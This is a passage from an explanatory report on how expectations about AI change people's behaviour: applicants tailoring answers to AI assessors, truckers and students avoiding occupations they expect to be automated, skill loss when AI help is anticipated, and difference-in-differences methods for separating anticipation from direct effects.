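Employers could also explain what the AI rewards. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) recommends "radical transparency" about this and regular audits to check whether applicants are becoming more alike. The Kenyan results support part of this advice, since people who saw the rule were less likely to change their behaviour in the wrong direction. But they also gamed the rule more effectively, and the predictions became less accurate. Björkegren and colleagues cite a case from Colombia with much higher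 stakes, in which local officials learned how a welfare programme decided who was eligible and then manipulated it by an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

Disclosure is therefore safest when the behaviour it encourages is useful in itself or hard to fake. Telling applicants that an AI will score a supervised work sample gives them a reason to practise the work, whereas telling them that it will score how often they use analytical words mainly gives them a reason to use those words. Employers should not reassure applicants that an AI values intuition, as in Study 5b, unless they have checked that it does.

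### Whether the shift fades with experience

People might stop performing for an AI once they have more experience of it, but there is little evidence of this so far. In Study 2, Goergen and colleagues found no significant link between the size of the shift and how much people knew about AI or used it in daily life. The shift was stronger among younger people (p = 0.03), but they tested more than a dozen characteristics, so one result like this could easily be chance. General familiarity with AI is also different from having an AI assess you repeatedly and learning how it scored you.

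Abel and colleagues did give feedback. A week after the writing task, volunteers learned whether their message had scored above or below the median, then wrote a campaign slogan without pay. Those who learned from an AI that they had scored below the median wrote for about 13 seconds less than those who learned it from people. This difference of about a fifth is only suggestive, because the standard error was nearly 8 seconds. It is also partly a direct effect, since volunteers were reacting to a real rating as well as an expectation.

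Volunteers still considered the AI less fair and less able to recognise good messages, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these attitudes are hard to change. But without performance pay, the gap in perceived ability roughly halved, from 1.1 points to 0.6. This was mostly because volunteers lost confidence in the human raters, whose average ability rating fell from 7.9 to 7.1. Experience may therefore narrow the gap in how people rate AI and human assessors without improving their opinion of the AI. The experiment did not test whether people stop exaggerating their analytical side.

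Job applicants have little opportunity to learn whether AI really prefers analytical people, because a rejection rarely comes with an explanation. Their belief could even become true. If applicants who present themselves as analytical get most of the jobs, the firm will have few successful employees who presented themselves differently, and a model trained on its best staff may score analytical answers higher.

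A researcher could test whether the shift fades by assessing the same people every month for a year. A random half would learn how the AI had scored each answer, and everyone would say beforehand what they thought the AI rewarded. Each month, a different random group would describe themselves without being assessed, since people's ordinary self-descriptions may also change after months of practice.

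## Avoiding skills and jobs that AI is expected to take over

Josephine Timperman, the student in Ohio, moved away from analytics because she expects AI to do much of the work. Economists have studied this kind of avoidance most closely among truck drivers, because forecasters predicted self-driving trucks long before many were on the road.

### When to leave a job that may disappear

Salman (2025), in *End of the Road?*, sets out a simple rule for deciding whether to stay in an occupation. A worker stays if

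w_i/(r + δ) ≥ w_j/r − c

w_i is yearly pay in the current occupation, w_j is yearly pay in the best alternative, and r is the interest rate on safe savings. δ is the worker's own estimate of the yearly risk that automation will displace them, and c is the cost of switching, such as retraining and lost seniority. An income of w a year forever is worth w/r today, because w/r in savings would earn w a year in interest. If the income has a yearly chance δ of ending, its value falls to w/(r + δ).

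Suppose truck driving pays $50,000 a year, another job pays $45,000, and the interest rate is 5%. With no risk of automation, a career in driving is worth $1,000,000 and the alternative $900,000. If people put the risk at 1% a year, driving is worth $50,000/0.06, or about $833,000. A newcomer, who has no switching cost, takes the other job. A driver who would have to spend $100,000 to switch stays, because the other job would be worth only $800,000 after that cost. To attract newcomers again, driving would have to pay $54,000 (6% of $900,000).

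With these figures, newcomers decide against becoming drivers once they estimate the risk at more than about 0.56% a year, but current drivers don't leave until they estimate it at more than 1.25%. Between those two levels, a survey of current drivers would show no change in behaviour, because the people who changed their plans never became drivers.

Taken literally, the rule assumes that a displaced driver never earns anything again. If displaced drivers could pay the $100,000 and move to the $45,000 job, driving would be worth about $967,000 at a 1% risk, and newcomers would choose it unless they thought the risk was above 5%. Fear of automation would then have to be much stronger to discourage them.

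### Fewer, older and better-paid workers

The workers in Salman's model live forever, so the rule can't show how age affects the decision. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) models workers whose careers have two halves. Everyone chooses an occupation when young, and only some get the chance to change it later. Once people learn that a technology may wipe out demand for an occupation, fewer young workers join it, so employers have to pay extra, called an obsolescence rent, to fill the jobs.

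Suppose a job pays $60,000 a year now, and there is a one in three chance that the technology will cut this to $30,000 by the second half of a young worker's career. The expected later pay is $50,000. If half of workers get the chance to move, a young worker has a 50% chance of being stuck with the later pay and so gives it half weight. Ignoring interest, the job is worth ($60,000 + 0.5 × $50,000)/1.5, or about $56,700 a year. An older worker who is free to move considers only the current $60,000. Someone who would accept no less than $58,000 a year therefore takes the job at 55 but not at 25.

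The model predicts that employment falls, pay rises and the workforce ages before the technology arrives, and that pay collapses when it does. Rising pay in an occupation can therefore mean that workers are pessimistic about its future, although it usually looks like good news.

Cavounidis and colleagues tested these predictions on teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. They date "anticipatory dread" to roughly 1910–1919, when motor trucks were clearly coming but horses still did most local haulage. By their count, the number of teamsters fell by 17% between 1910 and 1920, then by 49% over the next decade. Men who were 20 in 1910 were about a third less likely to have become teamsters by 1920 than men of the same age a decade earlier, while the oldest workers were more likely to join than before. Labourers, a much larger group with similar pay and many of the same workers, showed no comparable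 shift towards older entrants.

The increase in older entrants is the most persuasive result. A declining occupation can age simply because young people stop joining it and older workers have nowhere else to go, but that wouldn't lead older people to join it.

The evidence on employment and pay is weaker. The published census figures, which define the occupation differently, show a fall of only 5% between 1910 and 1920. The United States also had just over a million registered trucks by 1920, up from about 10,000 in 1910, so some teamsters had probably already lost work to them, which would be a direct effect of trucks rather than an effect of expecting them. Cavounidis and colleagues reply that lost work should have lowered pay, whereas teamsters' union wages in five cities had risen by about 8% relative to those in similar trades by 1919, before falling by about 20% in a single year. But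 the increase was only marginally significant and came in 1917–1919, when the war was drawing young men into the army. The wage series also starts in 1913, three years into the period of dread, so it has no baseline from before the dread began.

An earlier version of *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar pattern among dressmakers and milliners, whom factory-made clothing later displaced. The total number of women in these trades grew slightly between 1900 and 1910, but the share of employed 25-year-old women who worked in them fell from 8.6% to 5.0%. Among employed women over 55, the share fell from 5.3% to 4.8%. An assessor who looked only at total employment would have missed the decline among younger women.

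The 2024 version also covers modern occupations, using a 2013 forecast by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of which jobs computers would take over by 2030. Between 2005 and 2019, employment grew about 3.5% a year more slowly in an occupation with a forecast risk of 100% than in one with a risk of zero. Weekly earnings grew about 0.4% a year faster, and the average age of workers also rose faster. These results fit the model, but nobody asked the workers what they expected. Many had probably never heard of the forecast, and half the period had passed before it came out.

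### Truck drivers with friends in robotaxi cities

Waymo opened driverless taxi services to the public in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco and other cities between 2017 and 2024. Robotaxis don't carry freight, so they take no work from long-distance truckers, but they may convince truckers that their own jobs will be automated next. In the forum example's terms, d stays close to 0 while b rises.

Salman used yearly counts of active driving licences in every California postal area to compare areas that got robotaxis with others in the same county. The two groups had followed similar trends before the robotaxis launched. Afterwards, heavy-truck licences as a share of all licences fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage points more in the robotaxi areas.

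This effect is suspiciously large. Only 2.8% of licences in the average California area are for heavy trucks, so the fall is between a fifth and a third of that average. Waymo may also have chosen to operate in neighbourhoods that truckers were already leaving because of rising rents. Salman adjusted for income, education and population density, but used one set of figures for 2017–2021, which can't capture how an area changed afterwards.

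To avoid this problem, Salman turned to New York State, where Waymo did not offer rides. Facebook publishes an index of how likely users in any two places are to be friends. Salman used it to calculate how much of each New York area's friendship network lay in places with robotaxis, and how this share grew as Waymo expanded. The idea is that drivers with friends in San Francisco hear more about self-driving cars than drivers a few miles away whose friends live elsewhere.

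When an area's exposure through friends was one standard deviation higher, heavy-truck licences fell as a share of all licences issued the following year by 23 basis points (0.23 percentage points), or about 9% of the average share. The standard error is 9 basis points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 40. Among drivers aged 42 or younger the fall was 41 basis points, as the theory predicts, since they have more working years to lose. But the standard error for that estimate is 19 basis points, so the difference between younger drivers and everyone else could easily be due to chance. Salman also notes that younger people may simply see more about self-driving cars online.

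People with friends in San Francisco may differ from their neighbours in ways unrelated to robotaxis, such as hearing about better jobs in technology. Salman checked this with placebo tests, which repeat an analysis where no effect should appear. He matched each robotaxi area to a similar place without robotaxis and calculated New Yorkers' exposure to those places instead. Having friends there made no statistically significant difference to truck licences.

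Salman also looked at licences for buses and smaller trucks. After all the adjustments, these did not fall where people had more friends in robotaxi areas. This is evidence against a general retreat from driving jobs, but it is a less convincing placebo test than the one with matched cities, because bus drivers also have some reason to worry about self-driving vehicles. Salman argues that bus and delivery drivers spend more of their time on tasks the technology doesn't affect, such as customer service and unloading.

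A national census survey shows an effect in the same direction, but much smaller. A one standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 1.2% fall in the share of workers who drive for a living, compared with a 9% fall in licences in New York. The difference may be partly because the survey data end in 2021 and include delivery drivers. In more exposed areas, the remaining drivers worked about 12 minutes longer a week and earned slightly more. Salman suggests that these drivers were saving in case they lost their jobs. They were also less likely to have a mortgage, though the evidence for this is weak (p ≈ 0.08).

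Finally, Salman used shopping records from 2,365 households to look for signs of anxiety. After the San Francisco launch in 2021, households in the "driver" category with more friends in robotaxi areas spent $2.60 a month more on alcohol and tobacco, an increase of 15%, while their total spending didn't change significantly. Households in other occupations showed no such increase. This is the weakest part of an otherwise careful argument. The study didn't measure what drivers believed, so spending on alcohol and tobacco is its only evidence that news from friends changed their expectations. People buy these products for many reasons, and factory workers make up about half of the "driver" category.

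Salman extrapolates from New York to a national loss of about 180,000 drivers, or 9% of the country's 2 million heavy-truck drivers. This confuses new licences with existing drivers. New York licences last eight years, so if about an eighth of drivers get or renew one each year, a 9% fall would remove about 22,500 drivers in the first year. Losing all 180,000 would take eight years at that rate. Salman also assumes that all heavy-truck drivers face the same threat. FreightWaves' *Driverless days ahead* reports an estimate by the sociologist Steve Viscelli that only about 294,000 of them have the long-distance jobs most at risk.

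### How a shortage can speed up automation

If people avoid an occupation because they expect machines to take it over, employers have to pay more for the workers who remain, which makes machines a better investment. Salman calls this a possible self-fulfilling prophecy.

Suppose a self-driving system costs $60,000 a year per truck, and its price falls by 5% a year. If drivers earn $50,000, the system becomes cheaper than a driver after about three and a half years. If fear of automation has pushed drivers' pay up to $54,000, this happens after about two years, so the fear brings the job losses forward by about 18 months.

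Salman proposes this loop without testing it, although he cites earlier research suggesting that scarce labour encourages firms to automate. The obsolescence rent partly offsets the loop, because higher pay attracts older workers and eases the shortage. The loop should also matter little where the technology doesn't yet work, since no realistic pay rise would lead a firm to buy a self-driving truck that doesn't work.

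Trucking shows how hard the loop would be to detect. According to NBER's *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024), the industry's trade association reported a historic shortage of drivers in 2021, along with large pay rises and an ageing workforce. The theory predicts this pattern, but the pandemic could also have caused it. Cavounidis and colleagues note that self-driving trucks have seemed five years away for a decade, and they call the evidence on today's truckers "very mixed".

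### Which way students are moving

Students can respond to predictions about AI more easily than truckers with families and mortgages can. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports an October 2025 survey of 3,801 US students, run with the Lumina Foundation, in which 16% had changed their major because of AI. Among bachelor's students, 13% had done so, and 42% had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing. According to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), 71% of students in vocational fields and 70% in technology had given it that much thought, compared with 52% in engineering.

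The survey recruited students from an online panel that anyone could join and, like the union surveys, asked people to name the cause of their own behaviour. About 30% of US undergraduates change their major within three years, according to a 2017 report by the Department of Education. Some who would have switched anyway may give AI as the reason.

The published results also did not cover which subjects students left and which they chose. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, pointed out that a student worried about AI could either avoid the fields it affects or enter them to learn to work with it. They ranked degrees by how many of their graduates' usual tasks AI could help with or take over. Enrolment in the most exposed fifth of degrees was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. Computer science enrolment fell by 8% between 2024 and 2025, but growth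 in engineering and business more than made up for it.

Goldman Sachs reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the bank's analysis of more than 180 majors, ranked by the risk that AI would displace workers in the jobs graduates take. In 2025–26, computer science and computer programming each lost more than a tenth of their students, while enrolment in engineering and healthcare rose by an average of about 3%. The bank found a statistically significant shift away from risky majors, and this shift had not existed before 2024–25.

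The two analyses agree on most of the facts, including that computer science shrank and engineering grew. But Eckhardt and Goldschlag class engineering as highly exposed to AI, while Lichtenberg describes it as less exposed, so a new engineering student counts as moving towards AI in the first analysis and away from it in the second. Across all degrees, Eckhardt and Goldschlag also found that enrolment grew more slowly between 2024 and 2025 where exposure was higher. Their estimate is 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

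They doubted that the following year's figures would show students leaving AI-exposed degrees, because demand for graduates will also depend on how quickly AI spreads and how the tasks within each job change.

### Fear of the future or a bad job market now

A student might avoid computer science because AI may replace programmers in 2030, or because last year's graduates can't find work. The first reason is an expectation about AI, while the second is mainly a response to the current job market. Enrolment figures can't distinguish between the two, and employers' hiring may itself reflect AI.

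The job market for graduates was already weak. The Miami Herald reported in mid-2026 that 5.6% of college graduates aged 22 to 27 were unemployed, compared with 4.2% of the whole workforce. Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei noted that students have historically taken a few years to respond to job market changes, and suggested that they may be responding faster this time because AI is so prominent in the news. A faster response would be evidence that students are anticipating changes. But according to Lichtenberg, unemployment among recent graduates began to diverge from the overall rate in 2024, so a fall in enrolment in 2025–26 could also be an ordinary response to the weak job market after a year or so.

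Some of the decline may follow from an earlier boom. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *How Changing College Majors Are Reshaping the Future Workforce*, technology majors had surged in the preceding years, while enrolment in liberal arts and humanities fell by nearly 30% between 2018 and 2023. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so it did not cause most of that shift. Computer science enrolment also fell for several years after the dot-com crash of 2000, when few students expected AI to write software.

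Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite a 2026 paper by Morgan Frank and colleagues, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. It also found that, after ChatGPT's launch, graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed skills earned more and found jobs more quickly. These outcomes alone would have given students a reason to stay.

Expectations about AI probably explain part of the fall in computer science enrollment. Many students say that AI made them change their major, and Goldman Sachs found no shift away from risky majors before 2024–25. Nobody has yet shown how large that part is. A better test would compare subjects whose recent graduates did equally well in the job market but whose prospects under AI looked very different. If students moved away from the subject with the worse forecast, current unemployment couldn't explain it.

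### Giving people forecasts at random

In an information experiment, researchers give randomly chosen people information to shift their expectations, then measure what they do. Salman says the ideal test of his theory would be to change workers' expectations at random, but he thinks this is probably infeasible outside a laboratory.

*Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) reports a representative survey in Germany. Most respondents underestimated how much of their work machines could do. The researchers told a random group the estimated figure for their own occupation. These people became more worried about their careers, and those in the most automatable jobs became about five percentage points more willing to take further training. Expecting automation can therefore encourage people to learn as well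 as discourage them, although people who say they are willing to train may not do it.

Changing what students expect to earn has had limited effects on what they study. In *Determinants of College Major Choice*, Wiswall and Zafar (2015) told students at New York University what graduates in different fields earned. The students revised their expectations of their own earnings, and some changed their plans, but their choices depended more on how much they liked a subject than on what it paid. A forecast about AI may have a different effect, because it can also make a subject seem pointless.

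Such experiments only work if people believe the information. When Menon and Zhang tried to change expectations about AI in this way, beliefs barely changed, so an experiment like theirs can't show whether expectations affect behaviour.

If a leaflet barely changes students' beliefs about AI, a study needs far more students to detect any effect on enrolment. Suppose half of the students considering computer science go on to choose it, and that believing AI will replace programmers makes a student 20 percentage points less likely to do so. If the leaflet raises the share who believe this from 50% to 70%, enrolment differs by 4 points between the leaflet group and the control group, and a study with about 2,450 students in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the leaflet raises the share only to 52%, enrolment differs by 0.4 points, and the study would need about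 245,000 students in each group for the same chance.

People may ignore a leaflet because they have already read dozens of predictions about AI. A friend who rides in a driverless taxi every week could be more convincing. This may be why Salman found effects on licences even though it is hard to change minds in survey experiments. Researchers have registered two further trials, *Anticipating AI* and *Adapting to AI*. Registration commits researchers to a plan before they see the data, which makes it harder to report only the outcomes that showed an effect.

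### Practising less because help will be at hand

Unlike Timperman, some people stay in their field but put less effort into a skill because they expect AI to help whenever they need it. Licence and enrolment records can't show this, because a student who lets AI write her code is still enrolled in computer science. Measuring it requires testing what people can do without help.

The best-known evidence predates chatbots. In *Google Effects on Memory*, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner (2011) had people type 40 trivia statements into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. They told half the participants that the computer would save the statements and the other half that it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased remembered more, whether or not they had been asked to memorise them. This is a clear anticipatory effect, since nobody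 could look anything up during the memory test. In another experiment, people remembered which folder a statement was in better than what it said.

The researchers also reported that after hard trivia questions, people were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", and took this as a sign that the questions had made them think of computers. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including this one, and did not find the effect. Guido Hesselmann found no conclusive evidence for it in 2020 either. Neither replication tested whether people remember less when they expect a computer to save something.

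Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm tested that directly in 2021. They found that people remembered saved information less well only if they had reason to think the saving was reliable. It would be unwise to rely on an unfamiliar computer to keep information. The effect should therefore grow as people come to trust AI, and an experiment with an unfamiliar tool may understate it.

In 2015, Storm and Sean Stone found that people who saved one file before studying another remembered more of the second, apparently because saving the first freed up attention for the new material. Remembering less is therefore not always a loss, and researchers can learn little about harm from a drop in one skill unless they also measure what people did with the time or attention they saved.

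More recent studies of AI mostly measure the effects of using it, not the effects of expecting it to take over skills or jobs. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but did 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The harm did not require students to expect anything of AI, because copying answers from a chatbot is poor practice even for someone who knows they will take the exam alone.

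Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres began using AI to spot growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have lost the habit of searching carefully because the AI had been doing it for them, or they may have stopped working at a skill they no longer expected to need. The study does not separate these two explanations. The patients in the two periods may also have differed, since the researchers did not assign them randomly.

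A researcher could separate use from expectation by varying them independently among students learning to program:

| | Expect no AI in the final test | Expect AI in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Practise without AI | Ordinary learning | Effect of expectation alone |
| Practise with AI | Effect of use alone | Both together |

Everyone would then take the test without AI. If the top right group did worse than the top left group, expecting help would be the reason, because neither group had used any. Timing each student's practice would show whether they had practised for less time or had practised as long but paid less attention. The researcher would have to mislead half of the students about the test, so it couldn't count towards their grades, and any who had fallen behind should get the lessons again afterwards.

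## Separating anticipation from direct effects and coincidence

When a company announces an AI monitor and switches it on later, its employees' beliefs change before the system they work under does. An assessor who arrives afterwards can't vary expectation and use separately, as a researcher could with the programming students, but can still learn something about the effects of each from the time between the announcement and the launch.

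Suppose a company announces in March that an AI will monitor the staff forum at its northern office, and switches it on in June. The southern office never gets a monitor. The table shows weekly posts at each office, with the level before the announcement set to 100.

| | Before the announcement | After the announcement | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed group (north) | 100 | 90 | 85 |
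| Unexposed group (south) | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Posts fell by 15 in the north and by 2 in the south, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the full effect is −13. Of that, −10 came before the monitor ran. An assessor who started counting in April would miss this anticipatory effect even with a comparison group, because they would compare a fall of 5 with a fall of 2 and report an effect of −3.

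The −3 may not be the direct effect either. It measures the effect of switching the monitor on only if fear alone would still have reduced posting by exactly 10 posts. If employees had begun to relax, and fear alone would have reduced it by only 5 posts by the summer, then switching the monitor on accounts for −8. Even the −8 could include the effect of new fear, for example among people who saw a colleague get a warning.

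### What the subtraction assumes

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that posts in the north would also have fallen by 2 if nobody had planned a monitor. It also assumes that the monitor had no effect on the south. If southern employees wrote 4 fewer posts because they heard about it, the south would otherwise have risen to 102, and the full effect in the north would be −17.

Economists often add a no-anticipation assumption, that nobody reacts to a policy before it starts. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that the usual formula for this assumption only rules out a future policy changing the past, which can't happen anyway. Researchers actually worry that people will react to the plan, so Piccininni and colleagues treat the plan and its implementation as separate causes.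 They show that if the plan affects later behaviour only by being carried out, difference-in-differences gives the effect of the policy minus the plan's earlier effect on the baseline. For the forum, that is −13 − (−10) = −3.

The economists Jaap Abbring and Gerard van den Berg warned that people may act on knowing when a future treatment will happen. In a 2003 paper on how long people stay unemployed, they allowed jobseekers to know how likely a benefit sanction was, but not its date. This is a weaker and more realistic assumption than assuming jobseekers know nothing about it. However, a known risk of sanctions affects everyone who might get one, so comparing people before and after a sanction misses part of the system's effect. Comparing employees an AI has flagged with those it hasn't would likewise miss the fear that both groups share.

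Difference-in-differences can also miss anticipation when the comparison group shares the expectation. If southern employees had assumed that their office would be next, both offices might have fallen to 90 after the announcement, and the estimated anticipatory effect would have been zero.

An assessor who suspects anticipation can move the baseline back to before the announcement, but parallel trends must then hold over a longer period, as Sant’Anna (2025) explains in *Causal Inference using Difference-in-Differences*. He adds that when the parallel-trends and no-anticipation assumptions both fail, the data may not show it. If the northern office had been growing fast enough to gain 10 posts that spring, an anticipatory loss of 10 would have left a flat line, as if there had been no reaction.

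### When a series moves early

A fall before deployment may have nothing to do with the system. In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter found that people who joined US government training programmes had unusually low earnings in the year before they started, a pattern economists now call Ashenfelter's dip. People often sign up for training because they have just lost a job, and many would have seen their earnings recover without the training. If someone's pay drops from $30,000 to $24,000 before a course and returns to $30,000 after it, a comparison with the year before attributes the $6,000 rise to the course, even if the person's pay would have risen anyway.

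Companies may also buy AI monitors because something has gone wrong. If layoffs reduce posting on a forum and worried managers respond by ordering a monitor, the drop will precede deployment, but the monitor will not have caused it. But anticipation can also cause a drop like this. For example, an unemployed person who knows that a good course starts in the spring may stop looking for work in the winter.

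The estimated effect can depend heavily on how an assessor interprets early movement. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, studied US states that capped punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish wrongdoing. The number of doctors started rising well before the caps took effect. States may have adopted caps for reasons connected with the growing supply of doctors, or doctors may have moved early because they expected the caps, which newspapers had discussed for years. The estimated effect of the caps was 1.1% in a model without anticipation. When the early rise was treated as anticipation, the estimates were 1.5–2.6% after the caps, plus 0.9–1.9% in each of the two years before.

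Malani and Reif don't offer a test that separates the two readings, and they acknowledge that the pattern could reflect both. Assessors have to rely on other evidence, such as when people learned of the plan and whether they had anything to gain by acting early. This evidence is sometimes enough. For example, page views of the terrorism articles fell in May 2013, but nobody had told the public that disclosures were coming, so people could hardly have been anticipating them.

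In their model, anticipation also matters after deployment, because behaviour in any month depends on both whether the policy is running and whether people expect it to continue. A monitor that people expect to last a week may bother them less than one they expect to be permanent, even if both do the same things that week.

Researchers commonly test whether the two groups' trends already differed before the event, and proceed if they find no statistically significant difference. In *Pre-test with Caution* (2022), Jonathan Roth simulated this test using data modelled on papers in leading economics journals. A difference in trends that the test would catch only half the time could produce a large bias. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the estimated effect, and a supposed 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 24% of the time.

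*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) replaces this pass-or-fail test with bounds. One version finds the most that the groups diverged between neighbouring periods before the event, then assumes that, without the event, they would have diverged by at most M times that amount in each later period.

Suppose the gap between the two offices never shifted by more than 2 posts from one quarter to the next before the announcement. Suppose also that the last column of the table is two quarters after the baseline. With M = 1, coincidence could account for up to 4 posts by then, so the full effect lies between −17 and −9. The effect could be zero only if M were at least 3.25. Sampling error would make these ranges wider.

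The answer depends on which date the assessor treats as the event. If she chooses deployment, the 10-post drop after the announcement counts as evidence that the offices were already diverging, and with M = 1 the −3 could be anything from −13 to +7. Choosing that date treats the anticipatory effect as a coincidence, so she should date the event to when people first heard about the monitor.

### Threats, letters and people a policy can't touch

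Some studies isolate the effect of expectation by looking at people before a policy is applied to them, or at people it can't legally be applied to. These studies depend on the exclusion restriction, so each needs an argument that the threat changed behaviour only through expectation.

In the 1990s, Kentucky required some unemployed people to attend job-search and training services or risk losing their benefits. The state scored claimants on how long it expected them to stay on benefits. When an office had too few places for everyone with the same score, it chose among them at random. Dan Black, Jeffrey Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective Than the Services Themselves?*, found that claimants required to attend spent about 2.2 fewer weeks on benefits than those who weren't. They also received about $143 less in benefits and earned over $1,050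 more in the following year. Most of the effect came from a sharp rise in people who stopped claiming early on.

A service can't have helped somebody who left before attending it, so the early exits are good evidence of an anticipatory effect. The requirement could have broken the exclusion restriction if it also suggested that the state was checking claims more closely, which would have frightened off people who were working while claiming. An assessor should compare everyone called to services with everyone who wasn't, week by week. Comparing people who attended with people who left early would reintroduce the selection bias that random selection removed, because those who left early probably had better job prospects.

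*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Henrik Kleven and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, using a threat that people couldn't avoid but could prepare for. Before the filing deadline, some randomly chosen people received a letter saying that the tax authority would definitely audit their next return, while others were told there was a 50% chance of an audit. The letters led people to report more of the income that only they could declare, but had no effect on income that employers and banks had already reported to the tax authority, which people had little opportunity to hide.

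Nobody had audited these returns yet, so audits can't have directly caused any response to the letters. But a letter from the tax authority may also remind people of forgotten income or appeal to their sense of duty. The unchanged figures for income reported by employers and banks don't rule this out, since honest people had little to correct there either. Stating different audit probabilities helps, because a reminder should work equally well at 50% and 100%. An employer could do the same by telling some randomly chosen employees that an AI will review all their messages and others that it will review half.

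Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang, in *Fear and the Safety Net* (2018), studied how a US immigration enforcement programme affected Hispanic citizens, whom the government couldn't deport. Under Secure Communities, introduced county by county from 2008, officials checked the immigration status of anyone the local police arrested. The programme led to the removal of about 380,000 immigrants. Hispanic citizens became less likely to sign up for food stamps and for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The declines were larger in households that included noncitizens and in places where fear of deportation was greatest, and smaller in sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration officials.

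Robotaxis are useful for studying truck drivers for the same reason, since they don't carry freight. But the reasoning has a weakness, because a citizen whose husband is deported has suffered a direct effect even though no official could deport her. She may stop claiming food stamps because he used to fill in the forms, or because she moves away. Losing his wages would give her more reason to claim, which would hide some of the effect of fear. Alsan and Yang conclude that fear spreading through people's social networks fits the evidence better than stigma or a lack of information about benefits. The argument would be strongest for citizens with no noncitizen relatives, but they also had less to fear.

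### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The fall in entry-level employment is the most closely watched possible anticipatory effect of AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP payroll records to compare occupations by how much of their work a language model could do or help with. It reported that employment of workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to others, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

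In an August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the gap at 19%. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This simpler measure isn't comparable with the earlier 16%, but it put the gap at 15% in July 2025, so the gap has continued to grow.

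Firms have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Young workers have also become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and the drop was no smaller where exposure to AI was highest. This rules out the simplest explanation, that companies fire their junior staff when AI arrives.

The comparison is a form of difference-in-differences, which requires parallel trends, and the two groups of occupations did not have them. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, because office jobs survived the pandemic better. By November 2022, relative employment had fallen back to roughly its 2018–2019 level, and it has since fallen about 17 points further. The decline averaged about 0.45 points a month before ChatGPT, the supposed cause, and 0.4 points a month afterwards, so it did not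 speed up.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a return to normal should have stopped at the old level, whereas this decline continued for more than three years. This is a good argument that the end of the pandemic boom wasn't the only cause, but it doesn't show what kept the decline going. If Rambachan and Roth's bounds allow the occupations to keep diverging as fast as they did before ChatGPT, the whole 17 points could be a continuation of the earlier trend.

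The choice of whether to adjust for education makes the estimate even less certain. Without adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves this to 9 points, with a standard error of 5. The smaller figure is better if the pandemic harmed graduates' skills or hurt their job market in some other way. But AI is particularly good at what people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect, which would make the larger figure better.

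ADP's clients also aren't typical of the whole economy. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for 2022–2024 was 2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The decline in office industries therefore looks real, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% to young workers everywhere.

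### Critics and newer evidence

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Iscenko and Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, question whether AI is behind the fall in entry-level hiring. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises their view as being that broader economic forces may be the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the 18-point gap barely changed. However, they acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms. The gap also kept growing long after rates had peaked, which is more persuasive evidence against interest rates as the cause.

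Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), suggest remote work as another cause. Accounting for it greatly weakened the link between AI and hiring in their data from online profiles and job adverts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link. Differences between the two data sources may explain the disagreement.

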